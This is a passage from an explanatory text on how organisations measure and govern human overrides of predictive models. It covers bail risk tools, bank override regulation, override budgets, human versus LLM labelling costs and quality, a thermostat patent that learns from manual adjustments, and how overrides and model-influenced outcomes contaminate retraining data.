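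Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that professional judgement can absorb arbitrary differences between models. This is reassuring for applicants, whose prospects did not depend on which of two equally good models the university used. But the result would have been the same if officers had barely looked at the scores, and then the model could have done little good either. The university gave officers the score as a rough signal to help them set priorities, without a recommendation, so strictly speaking they had nothing to override. The experiment was also deliberately designed not to test whether the officers chose well, because admissions have no single right answer.

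In the courts, where decisions come closer to having a right answer, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions. They also find little evidence on when overrides make those decisions better or worse. Angelova and colleagues' bail study suggests that the effect depends heavily on which judge overrides the tool. A court might let the best tenth of its judges depart from the tool freely and hold the others to it, but it would first have to identify them. The study's estimates are too imprecise to pick out individuals, and apart from police experience, judges' backgrounds are almost no help in predicting who does better. Angelova and colleagues instead propose adding the facts that the best judges rely on, such as mental health or financial resources, to the model, so that those facts count in every case, regardless of the judge.

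## How engineers measure whether overrides help

Angelova and colleagues could compare bail judges with a risk tool because the court's rota happened to assign similar defendants to judges who differed greatly in leniency. Most organisations can't count on this, so they have to plan the comparison before they let people override a model.

Engineers need three error rates: one for the model alone, one for reviewers who never see its outputs, and one for reviewers who see the outputs and can override them. Comparing the model alone with reviewers who can override it shows what the overrides add, and comparing reviewers with and without the model shows what the model adds. A manager who knows only the error rates before and after the model was introduced can easily credit the reviewers with an improvement that came from the model.

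Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and people working without it make 150. Four teams then review the model's outputs on the same cases:

| Team | Override rate | Overrides in which the model was wrong | Errors after overrides | Compared with model alone | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 of 100 | 40 | −60 | −110 |
| B | 10% | 50 of 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
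| C | 10% | 10 of 100 | 180 | +80 | +30 |
| D | 2% | 18 of 20 | 84 | −16 | −66 |

Teams A, B and C have the same override rate, but A's overrides remove most of the model's errors, while C's nearly double them. Team B looks successful compared with people working alone, but its overrides achieve nothing. Team D overrides a fifth as often as B and gets better results. An engineer therefore can't tell from the override rate whether a team's overrides help, though a sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

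### Override logs and silent running

The easiest evidence to collect is a log that records the model's output, the final decision, the person who made it and, eventually, the outcome. Reviewers usually also choose a reason code from a fixed list. FICO, which sells credit scores, tells lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to drop vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". If one underwriter overrides the score frequently, the lender should find out whether she misunderstands the score or has noticed that the model is getting worse.

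A log shows where overrides cluster, and a cluster can point to a missing fact that developers could add to the model. But the log can't show how people would decide without the model, because everyone in it had seen the model's output. Reason codes record only what reviewers chose to report. Unless the log keeps both the original and the edited inputs, it will also miss informal adjustments like those of Virginia's pretrial officers.

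In a silent run, the organisation applies the model to live cases and stores its outputs without showing them to anyone, while people decide as they did before. Engineers can then see how often the model and the people disagree and, where the outcome is known, which was right. They can also check the software. A silent run might have exposed the false zeros in the child-protection hotline's scores before any worker relied on them. But it doesn't show what people will do once they see the outputs.

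### Randomising who sees the output

To find that out, the organisation has to show the output in some cases and withhold it in others, preferably at random. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for the first hearing after an arrest.

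The assessment is a points scale based on nine factors, mostly about criminal history, and age is the only demographic one. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and to have been rounded to whole numbers. The assessment therefore counts as a learned model. A fixed formula then uses the scores, along with matters such as the county's resources and its tolerance of misconduct, to recommend either a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free.

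Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the odd-numbered cases served as a silent run alongside the experiment. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't see or manipulate them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

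Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this experiment:

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
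| Share of cases in which they disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

An engineer who looked only at the even-numbered cases, where the judge saw the tool's recommendation, would report an override rate of 24.5 per cent. In the odd-numbered cases, where the judge didn't see it, the judge disagreed with the tool 30.1 per cent of the time, so showing the recommendation removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. The recommendation mainly changed which people had to post cash and barely changed the share who had to, which was about a quarter in both groups.

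To find out whether those changes were improvements, engineers have to count two kinds of mistake. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and engineers can count these from court records. A needless bail is a demand for cash from someone who would have come to court and committed no crime without it. Engineers can't count these from the records, because the records don't include how someone required to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

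Randomisation gets round the problem. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which reveals their good behaviour, or cash bail, which hides it. So if one group has more correct releases, it must have that many fewer needless bails:

change in needless bails = −(change in correct releases).

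Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 150 who don't. In 1,000 cases with it, she releases 620 who behave and 130 who don't. Mistaken releases fall by 20, and needless bails must also fall by 20, so total errors fall by 40, even though nobody knows how many needless bails there were in either group.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. They also looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, and compared how often the judge correctly released people with and without seeing the recommendation. They needed this comparison because a judge who disagrees with the tool will make some "correct overrides" even in cases where she never saw its recommendation. They found no clear evidence that she overrode the tool well. Imai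 and colleagues had earlier found that the assessment had little overall effect on her decisions, but they found suggestive evidence that it made her more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

These results cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, ahead of the final analysis. They also assume that what the judge sees in one case doesn't affect her decision in the next. A judge who sees the scores in half of her cases may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it in the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

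The experiment also tested the effect of seeing the recommendation, not the effect of being allowed to override it. Testing the latter directly would require a third group of cases in which the recommendation is final. A lender could do this for small loans, but a court that must leave the decision to a judge could not.

### Bounds for the model alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues made up for the missing group by calculating the best and worst results the tool could have had on its own. They knew what it recommended in every case. If it recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's behaviour showed which was right. They couldn't tell which was right when the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash.

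These made up 89 (9.4 per cent) of the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation. If all 89 defendants would have behaved, the judge made 89 mistakes that the tool would have avoided, and if none would have, she avoided 89 mistakes that the tool would have made. The difference between their error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

The other half of the experiment narrows this range. When the judge saw the recommendation, she demanded cash against the tool's advice from only 70 of 948 people, so the records show the behavior of more of the people the tool would release. Because the two groups differ only by chance, that information applies to both, and the range shrinks to at most about 15 points. Background facts about each case can narrow it further. In general, the more often people agree with a model, the more precisely engineers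 can estimate how it would perform without them.

The calculated ranges were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have produced more needless bails than the judge. For violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better only if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, so the judge's decisions were still clearly better if a mistaken release is almost three times as bad as a needless bail. Many people would say it is far worse than that, and at such ratios the data don't show whether the judge or the tool is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

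This result can be reconciled with the bail study, in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than a similar tool. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so they tested only how well each ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool had to use its own cut-offs, which were harsh. It recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants, but only about 5 per cent were recorded as committing a new violent crime. Unless cash bail was preventing many more such crimes, following the tool would have meant needless cash bail for at least 30 per cent of all defendants, however well it ranked them. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against adopting the tool's recommendations as they stand, but weak evidence against its risk scores. An engineer who gets a result like this should try a different cut-off before discarding the model.

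The same method can evaluate a model that no judge has used, as long as researchers can calculate its output for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and it also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They then looked for cases in which showing the assessment to the judge would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the violence flag was set and the other two scores were fairly high. This lowered the estimated error rate by only 1 percentage point.

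### How banks monitor overrides

Banks have formal rules for monitoring overrides because their models affect capital requirements as well as individual loans. A large bank may use its own models to rate how likely borrowers are to default, and these ratings help determine how much capital it must hold against losses. An overly generous override can therefore leave the bank with too little capital. The ECB's guide to internal models (2026) explains that banks in the euro area need the ECB's permission to use these models and must meet the conditions in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation.

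Lenders divide overrides by direction. A high-side override declines an applicant who scored above the cut-off, while a low-side override approves one who scored below it. Low-side overrides are easy to check because the bank makes the loan and sees whether the customer repays. High-side overrides leave no loan to observe. If there are many high-side overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants to see how they perform. The bank should choose them at random, since underwriters would probably pick the safest.

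Suppose a default costs the bank ten times what it earns from a loan that is repaid. Under the break-even rule, an underwriter should override the model's approval only if the applicant's chance of default is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If 12 per cent of the sampled loans default, the high-side overrides were worth making, even though 88 per cent of the people turned away would have repaid. But a sample of 100 loans would be too small to distinguish 12 per cent from 9, because the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

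FICO also advises lenders to check high-side overrides for disparate impact, which is harm to a legally protected group, whether intended or not. A bank's overrides could fail this check even if they make money.

Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document overrides of their rating models and analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) distinguishes between overriding a model's inputs, overriding its outputs, and using judgement to fill in qualitative inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management. A banker who raises the grade for management quality until the rating looks right changes the rating without overriding the model's output. Outside Europe, Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, similarly requires banks to identify who approves overrides and to track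 the performance of overridden ratings separately.

Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* sets out a further test for EU banks, which is to compare the model's performance before and after overrides. A bank could calculate how often, among all its rated borrowers, one who defaulted had a worse rating than one who did not, first using the model's ratings and then the ratings after overrides. If the figure falls from 75 to 72 per cent, the overrides have made the ratings less informative. Selective labels are less of a problem here than with loan applications, because the bank can see whether existing borrowers default, whatever their final rating.

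Guidance that US bank regulators issued jointly in 2011 describes overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or isn't working as intended (OCC, 2011). According to the guidance, a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its performance. Consistent improvement suggests that underwriters regularly know something useful that the model doesn't take into account.

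The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further by requiring banks to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially, because it no longer counts as fit for purpose. That is a reasonable response to Team A in the earlier table, but a bank with Team C would have to recalibrate or replace a good model because its staff overrode it badly. The EU approach handles this better because banks must improve the model if overrides are numerous, but must correct how staff use overrides if these have significantly reduced the model's predictive power.

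On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve had issued as SR 11-7, which is still a common reference. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no passage on overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and it mentions "overlays" and adjustments to a model that no longer performs as expected. It creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI.

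OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow. For now, US model-risk guidance has no specific provision for banks to track overrides, while EU law has one. The old advice is still technically sound, and a US bank can keep following it.

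### Limits on how often people may override

Some organisations also cap overrides. The CBUAE, for example, requires banks to limit how often staff override a model and by how much. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the break-even rule suggests capping the override rate at twice the model's error rate.

Overrides can also be scarce. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) consider a caseworker who has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, two households need the same place, and the default rule gives it to the needier one. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can use an override to give it the place. The extra benefit is the gain, Δ. She knows Δ for the current case but not for later ones.

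Let *V*(τ, *k*) be the most total welfare she can expect with τ periods and *k* overrides left. If she overrides now, she enters the next period with one override fewer. She should therefore do it only if

Δ ≥ *V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override for later.

In the smallest case, a caseworker has one override and two weeks in which to use it. Suppose the place would give each household an average of 10 extra months of stable housing, with many small benefits and a few large ones (an exponential distribution). If she saves the override, she can expect it to gain 5 months next week, counting the gain as zero if the default is already best. So she should use it this week only if it would gain at least 5 months, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. If she counted the benefit in dollars at $1,000 a month, the threshold would be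 $5,000, and she would use the override just as often.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. How often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, so multiplying all the benefits by the same amount, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change it. If a few cases benefit far more than the rest, she should save her overrides for them. In one extreme example with two periods, she uses her override in the first period less than 1 per cent of the time. If the benefits are more alike, she gains little by waiting and can use her overrides at a fairly steady rate.

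The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override, the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the placements, using 34 facts about each household, and counted a departure from the tree as an act of discretion.

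When the tree predicted transitional housing for a household, caseworkers were less likely to choose shelter instead if more people had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of 4.4 departures, one standard deviation, was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of that choice. It was also associated with 10 per cent higher odds of choosing transitional housing when the tree predicted shelter, though that result was only marginally significant. The odds that caseworkers deviated from the tree's prediction were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

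This is weak evidence that the caseworkers were budgeting their discretion. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts of scarcity would fit the vacancy results, and that Monday's cases may simply differ from those later in the week. The tree also summarises the caseworkers' habits, so some of their apparent discretion may be error in the tree. The finding is still useful to anyone who monitors override rates. A rate may fall after the beds fill up because staff have nowhere to send people, even if the model hasn't improved.

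The theory also assumes that the caseworker knows exactly what an override will gain and never makes a harmful one. Under that assumption, a cap can only reduce welfare, unless the number of places is limited. Real reviewers do make harmful overrides, and a cap prevents some of them, but a simple quota also prevents good ones because it limits overrides regardless of their quality. It would be better to track the results of each reviewer's overrides and tighten the limit for reviewers whose overrides fall below break-even.

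### What to record before approving an override policy

Before the first results arrive, an engineer should write down what would count as failure for each part of the system's purpose, because almost any override policy can look good on some measure afterwards.

| What to record | Part of the purpose | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome that matters, and how it differs from the model's target | Result | Nobody can say what a successful override would achieve |
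| Error rates for the model alone, people alone and people with the power to override, each with its margin of error | Result | Overrides do no better than the model alone |
| The cost of each kind of mistake, and the break-even point for overrides in each direction | Result | Overrides in one direction fall short of break-even |
| A way to learn about hidden outcomes, such as a random sample of declined applicants | Result | The organisation can check only one direction |
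| Differences between reviewers on similar cases | Consistency | The decision depends heavily on who reviews the case |
| Review time per case and per error avoided | Speed, freedom from manual work | Review takes up the time the model was meant to save |
| The source of the information behind each override | Independence from what the subject says | Most overrides rest on unverified claims |
| Override rates and error rates for each protected group | Limits | Overrides create or widen an unjustified gap |
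| Who may override, any cap, and the results that would suspend the policy | Limits | Nobody has the authority to stop it |

The log should also keep the model's original inputs and outputs, so that developers can recognise overridden cases if they later retrain the model on them.

A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. Team D's overrides were nearly always right and cut the number of errors from 100 to 84. But if the team spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 cases to find the 20 it overrides, it works for about 83 hours, or just over five hours per error avoided. That could be worthwhile for a hospital choosing patients for scarce treatment, but it probably defeats the purpose for the company that bought a model so that no clerk would have to read invoices.

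## Human labels in place of model outputs, and overrides as training data

A clerk who reads an invoice after a model has already read it is supplying a human label. The swap looks harmless, because developers usually train such a model on figures that clerks entered in the past. If the model only imitates clerks, then asking a clerk looks like going back to the original. (The hospital model that predicted spending is a different case, since a nurse's count of a patient's illnesses would answer a different question from the one the model was trained on.)

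Models can also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of how language researchers report their use of annotators, pairs of people gave the same answer 79.2 per cent of the time. The best model agreed 79.9 per cent of the time with the answers people settled on after resolving their disagreements, but only 74.8 per cent of the time with individual annotators. These averages don't show where the disagreements occur or what an organisation gives up to settle them by hand.

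### What people add and what they cost

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels of hostility towards immigrants in comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Six crowdworkers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority view of human annotators.

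| | Crowdworkers | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled | 5,000 | 25,974 |
| Total cost | $416 | $28 |
| Cost per comment | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Score of a classifier trained on 3,800 labels | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| Score of a classifier trained on 24,774 labels | not tested | 0.771 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed hostility and false alarms. They are for one of four classifiers. The full set of GPT-5.2 labels also produced higher scores than human labels on two of the others, while human labels produced the higher score on the fourth.

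Replacing the model's labels with human ones would mainly reduce speed and coverage. The full collection held 277,902 German comments. At the study's rates, labeling them all would take crowdworkers more than 1,400 paid hours and cost about $23,000, compared with about $300 for GPT-5.2. But the saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents per example on its task, close to the combined cost of three crowdworkers.

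Human labels would also be less consistent. The crowdworkers' agreement in the main round was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the most contested topics, two workers agreed on 56 to 69 per cent of comments, so a comment's label would depend heavily on who read it. A single model applies the same standard throughout, though another model may apply a different one. Given the same two questions, Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6 per cent of the comments hostile and GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8 per cent.

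Human labels add the most on a few topics. Averaged over 22 topics, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels 79 per cent of the time. But on border control, the share of comments it labelled hostile was 49 percentage points above the human share, and every other model set-up in the study had a similar excess. Hakimi and colleagues think the models reacted to border vocabulary used in a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. Having people review that one topic would change many labels at little cost.

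Other disagreements came from how the researchers asked the question. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement, it overstated hostility in comments about welfare and economic competition by 28.7 points. When they asked the two separate questions instead, the excess fell to 0.7 points. An engineer should check that the model and the reviewers are answering the same question before paying people to override the model.

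People also cope better with odd cases. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could identify videos that some advertisers would want to avoid in a set of 1,500 from social media. Two of the models classified a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug-related. All six failed to recognise a children's story because the storyteller wore a furry costume. On the same kind of measure as before, human reviewers scored 0.98 at a cost of $974, while the best models scored 0.91 for $28 to $56. The human figure is probably generous, since a senior colleague was checking reviews that were already done, and the researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company. The models are also several generations old. Still, an advertiser that badly wants to avoid mistakes might reasonably pay for human review.

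### A final answer, a check or a training example

How good a human label needs to be depends on how the organisation uses it. A label used as the final answer affects one case, and it is worth having if the reviewer meets the break-even condition. Human review can still keep some of the model's speed. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people checked a model's labels in every file, and the job took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. Checking a model's labels does carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept them too readily.

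People can also label a sample to check the model, without having to change any of its outputs. Suppose they label 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing the model's answers, and the model is wrong in 40. Its error rate is then about 10 per cent, give or take 3 points, whether it has handled five thousand cases or five million. At 8.3 cents a label, the check costs about $33, and it doesn't reduce the model's speed or coverage. Hakimi and colleagues still regard people as essential for such checks, even though GPT-5.2's labels usually trained better classifiers.

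A mistaken label does more damage as training data, because it affects every later case that resembles it. People's labelling mistakes are sometimes systematic. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical and scientific images. The platform mixes in test images with known answers and gives workers feedback on them. When the researchers changed the share of positives among the test images, workers labelled the other images differently, even though the share of positives among those had not changed. Collecting several labels per image does not necessarily fix this, since all the workers may err in the same direction.

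The choice of training labels also affects how well people can override the resulting model. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90 per cent confident in 2 to 14 per cent of their errors, compared with 11 to 30 per cent for those trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels. Many platforms send moderators only the cases in which a model is unsure, so moderators would never see a larger share of the errors made by the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels.

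### A thermostat that learns from being overruled

Overrides make the best training data when the system exists to serve the wishes of the person overriding it. A thermostat is an example, because the people in the house know best whether they are cold.

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, considered two designs of this kind in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*. EcoFactor owned three patents on heating and cooling systems, and the Patent Office's appeal board had found that the claims Google challenged were obvious in light of earlier inventions. The court upheld that finding on 8 July 2025 in a nonprecedential opinion. The main earlier invention was described in a patent application known as Ehlers. Judge Taranto's opinion describes Ehlers' energy management system as learning from users' adjustments to the indoor temperature and changing its settings accordingly.

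EcoFactor's '597 patent proposes a system that detects manual changes to a thermostat's settings and adapts to them, to seek the "best possible balance between comfort and energy savings". For example, if the heating comes on at seven and the owner now gets up at half past five, she will keep turning it up by hand because most thermostats are tedious to reprogram. The system includes a learned model that uses past readings to predict how fast the temperature in a particular house will change with the weather. A server uses these predictions to schedule setpoints, which are the thermostat's target temperatures.

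The server must first detect that somebody has changed the thermostat by hand. According to the patent, most thermostats neither record nor report manual changes. The server can't identify one from a changed setpoint alone, because it frequently changes the setpoint itself. The method in the patent's first claim therefore compares the actual setpoint with the scheduled one at the same moment and logs a manual change if they differ.

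The patent's description, which Google Patents reproduces in full, gives a more careful method. Let *dA* be the change in the actual setpoint since the last reading, *dS* the change in the schedule, and *sC* the net effect of any other automatic adjustments, such as a temporary energy-saving measure. The manual change is what remains:

*M* = *dA* − *dS* − *sC*.

Suppose the schedule drops from 70 to 64 degrees Fahrenheit at bedtime and an energy-saving program takes off one more. The thermostat should now read 63, but it reads 66. The actual change is −4, so *M* = −4 − (−6) − (−1) = 3, and the server registers that someone turned the heating up by 3 degrees. If nothing changes by the next reading, *M* is zero. A system that learned by comparing the two setpoints every minute could instead count one adjustment that lasted all night as hundreds.

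EcoFactor objected that Google's challenge had relied on the general idea of detecting manual changes rather than on a particular automated setpoint in Ehlers. The board considered the general idea sufficient, and the court agreed. The case was about whether the invention was obvious, so we can learn from it how such a thermostat works but not how much energy one saves.

### Passing wishes and lasting ones

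Once the server has detected an override, it must determine how long to keep it. The patent's examples do this with hand-written rules. The server restores the old setting after two hours if someone lowers the setpoint by at least 3 degrees when it is above 85 degrees outside and the house is more than 2 degrees warmer than its setpoint. Presumably the person was hot and wanted quick relief. If someone turns the heating up by at least 2 degrees shortly before the schedule would switch from "away" to "home", the server makes the switch early, since the person has probably come back sooner than expected. Neither rule changes the next day's schedule.

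To change the schedule itself, the server looks at a run of recent overrides along with facts such as the weather, and gives more weight to the latest ones so that it can adapt quickly to, say, a new job. A simple calculation shows why a run is so much more informative than a single override. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the household has begun getting up earlier. If it has, someone turns up the heating at half past five on 80 per cent of mornings, and if it hasn't, on 5 per cent. After one early override, the probability that the routine has changed is

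(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46 per cent.

A second early override the next morning raises it to 93 per cent, while a morning without one lowers it to 15 per cent. So the server should keep the schedule unchanged after one override and could sensibly change it after two.

The calculation treats mornings as independent, but they often aren't. A visiting relative or a bout of flu can produce a week of identical overrides that don't predict what the customer will want the week after. The patent sensibly guards against this by letting the server change the schedule on its own only if the customer has given permission. Otherwise, the server sends her a recommendation.

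If a thermostat learns the wrong lesson and leaves the owner cold, the owner soon corrects it with another override. But nobody is there to correct it when it heats an empty house. A system that learned only from overrides could therefore drift towards comfort and away from its other purpose, saving energy.

### When the decision becomes the truth

In most organisations, a person who overrides a model is trying to get a fact right but may be wrong. This becomes a problem if the database stores their decision as the correct answer.

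Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Reviewers override 40 of its answers, rightly in 24 cases and wrongly in 16. The number of errors falls from 100 to 92, so the overrides have helped. But now suppose that the organisation stores all 1,000 final decisions as correct labels and uses them to retrain the model:

| Stored labels | Number | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
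| Outputs that reviewers left alone | 960 | 76 |
| Overrides | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92 |

Measured against these labels, the old model appears to be wrong in only 40 cases, an error rate of 4 per cent, when its real error rate is 10 per cent. A new model that reproduced every stored label would appear to make no errors but would be wrong in 92 cases. Retraining on the overrides alone would be worse, because two in five of those labels are wrong. Developers may be tempted to do this because the overrides look like the cases the model most needs to learn from.

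The 16 mistakes do more harm if they have something in common. If they are scattered, correct labels in similar cases will tend to outweigh them. But the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were consistently harsh on defendants without a telephone number, even though lacking one did little to predict misconduct. A model trained on their decisions could learn the same harshness and would then apply it to every such defendant in the city, including those who would have come before a better judge.

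The remedy is to have the 40 cases labeled by someone who sees neither the model's answer nor the override, or to wait for an outcome that shows the correct label. If this gave all 40 cases correct labels, only 76 wrong labels would remain.

Knowing why the person overrode the model also helps. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes tracking clinicians' overrides separately according to their ability in the relevant area. When highly capable clinicians often override a recommendation, the model probably needs correcting. When less capable clinicians do, they may be unsure how to carry out the treatment safely, so the proposed system would keep the recommendation but add dosing steps and safety checks. This is more sensible than treating every override as evidence that the model is wrong, but it requires a fair measure of capability, which may be hard for hospitals to produce.

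Training on overrides is much safer for some tasks. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a deployed model that sorts comments on business software by topic. Two reviewers continually check and correct its labels, and developers retrain it on those corrections in batches. The reviewers work from written definitions. Relabelling a comment doesn't change what it is about, so if they get a label wrong, somebody can reread the comment and check.

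### Relabelling only the disputed cases

Checking labels takes a lot of work, so teams often focus on cases where a model disagrees with the existing labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this approach to build a test of how well models infer facts about a speaker from text. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find cases where its predictions differed from the original labels, then had people relabel a sample that included extra cases of this kind. They tested several models, including Claude, and warn that Claude's scores should be interpreted with its role in selecting the cases in mind. As a precaution, they hid the model's predictions from the first annotators.

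Relabelling only the cases where a model and the existing labels disagree can overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model disagrees with 100 of 1,000 existing yes-or-no labels, and careful reviewers side with the model in 40 of those. Its measured accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent. It could not have fallen, because the reviewers never looked at the 900 cases in which the model and the labels agreed. If both were wrong in 30 of these, the model's true accuracy is 91 per cent. Overrides miss such errors too, because they come only from cases where a reviewer noticed a problem. Reviewing a random sample of the undisputed cases would show roughly how common the missed errors are.

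### Errors that feed back

So far the mistakes have stayed in the database, but a model's output can also change what happens to people. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) showed early on how this affects retraining. It uses an intensive care example that the same group first discussed in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors move him to palliative care, and he dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

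To see how large this effect could get, the researchers ran simulations on about 31,000 hospital records. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours, retrained them every year, and tested each version on the following year's patients. They changed the record to a death after each wrong prediction of death with probability *p*, which they mostly set to 1, as if doctors followed every prediction and the patient always died.

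The models got worse over the years but could appear stable or improving when judged by the recorded outcomes. Complex models deteriorated more than simple ones when false alarms were common, because they fit the false labels better. Retraining often did more damage if developers threw away the old data. A silent run, the usual precaution before deployment, cannot reveal the problem because nobody acts on the predictions.

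In the worst case, if 500 of 10,000 patients would die anyway and the model raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the rest, the records will contain 2,400 deaths, about four-fifths of them caused by the model. Any hospital would notice that. With *p* at 0.05, the model would add 95 deaths to the 500, which would be appalling but easier to miss. The study is therefore good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence for how fast real models decay.

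The simulations also suggest that overrides help beyond the case at hand, because a doctor who rightly ignores a false alarm protects the patient and keeps a false label out of the training data. The models held up better when the researchers made a random half of the false alarms harmless than when they halved the number of false alarms by moving the cut-off.

The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to exclude from retraining every patient the model had predicted would die. In a real hospital, this would also discard every case in which a doctor overrode such a prediction, including the most informative ones.

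A correct prediction can also mislead the next model if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. If an alert leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and a new model may learn that such patients are safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem, which Adam and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition of error amplification. The problem can also spread between models. HealthITAnalytics reports a simulation study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which one model changed patients' care, which altered the records later models would learn from.

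Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied the retraining of a model already in clinical practice and suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could limit the contamination. A hospital must first identify those outcomes. Adam and colleagues propose asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a small random share of patients so as not to disrupt the ward. The difference between the two answers shows how much the model influenced the doctor, and developers can leave out the cases in which the model's predictions look unreliable.

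## Self-reports in place of model inferences

A thermostat can rely on its owner's report that she is cold, because she would gain nothing by lying. A social network takes a bigger risk if it accepts a 14-year-old's claim that he is 18. The boy gets something he wants by lying, and the network may have installed a model because children were lying about their age.

Both answers are self-reports. Unlike labels from hired annotators, they come from someone who will live with the decision. Replacing a model's inference with a self-report defeats the system's purpose if the person gains from a particular answer and the organisation adopted the model to avoid relying on what that person says. If neither is true, the self-report is often the better evidence, especially about wishes and feelings, which records capture poorly.

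### An age check that takes the user's word

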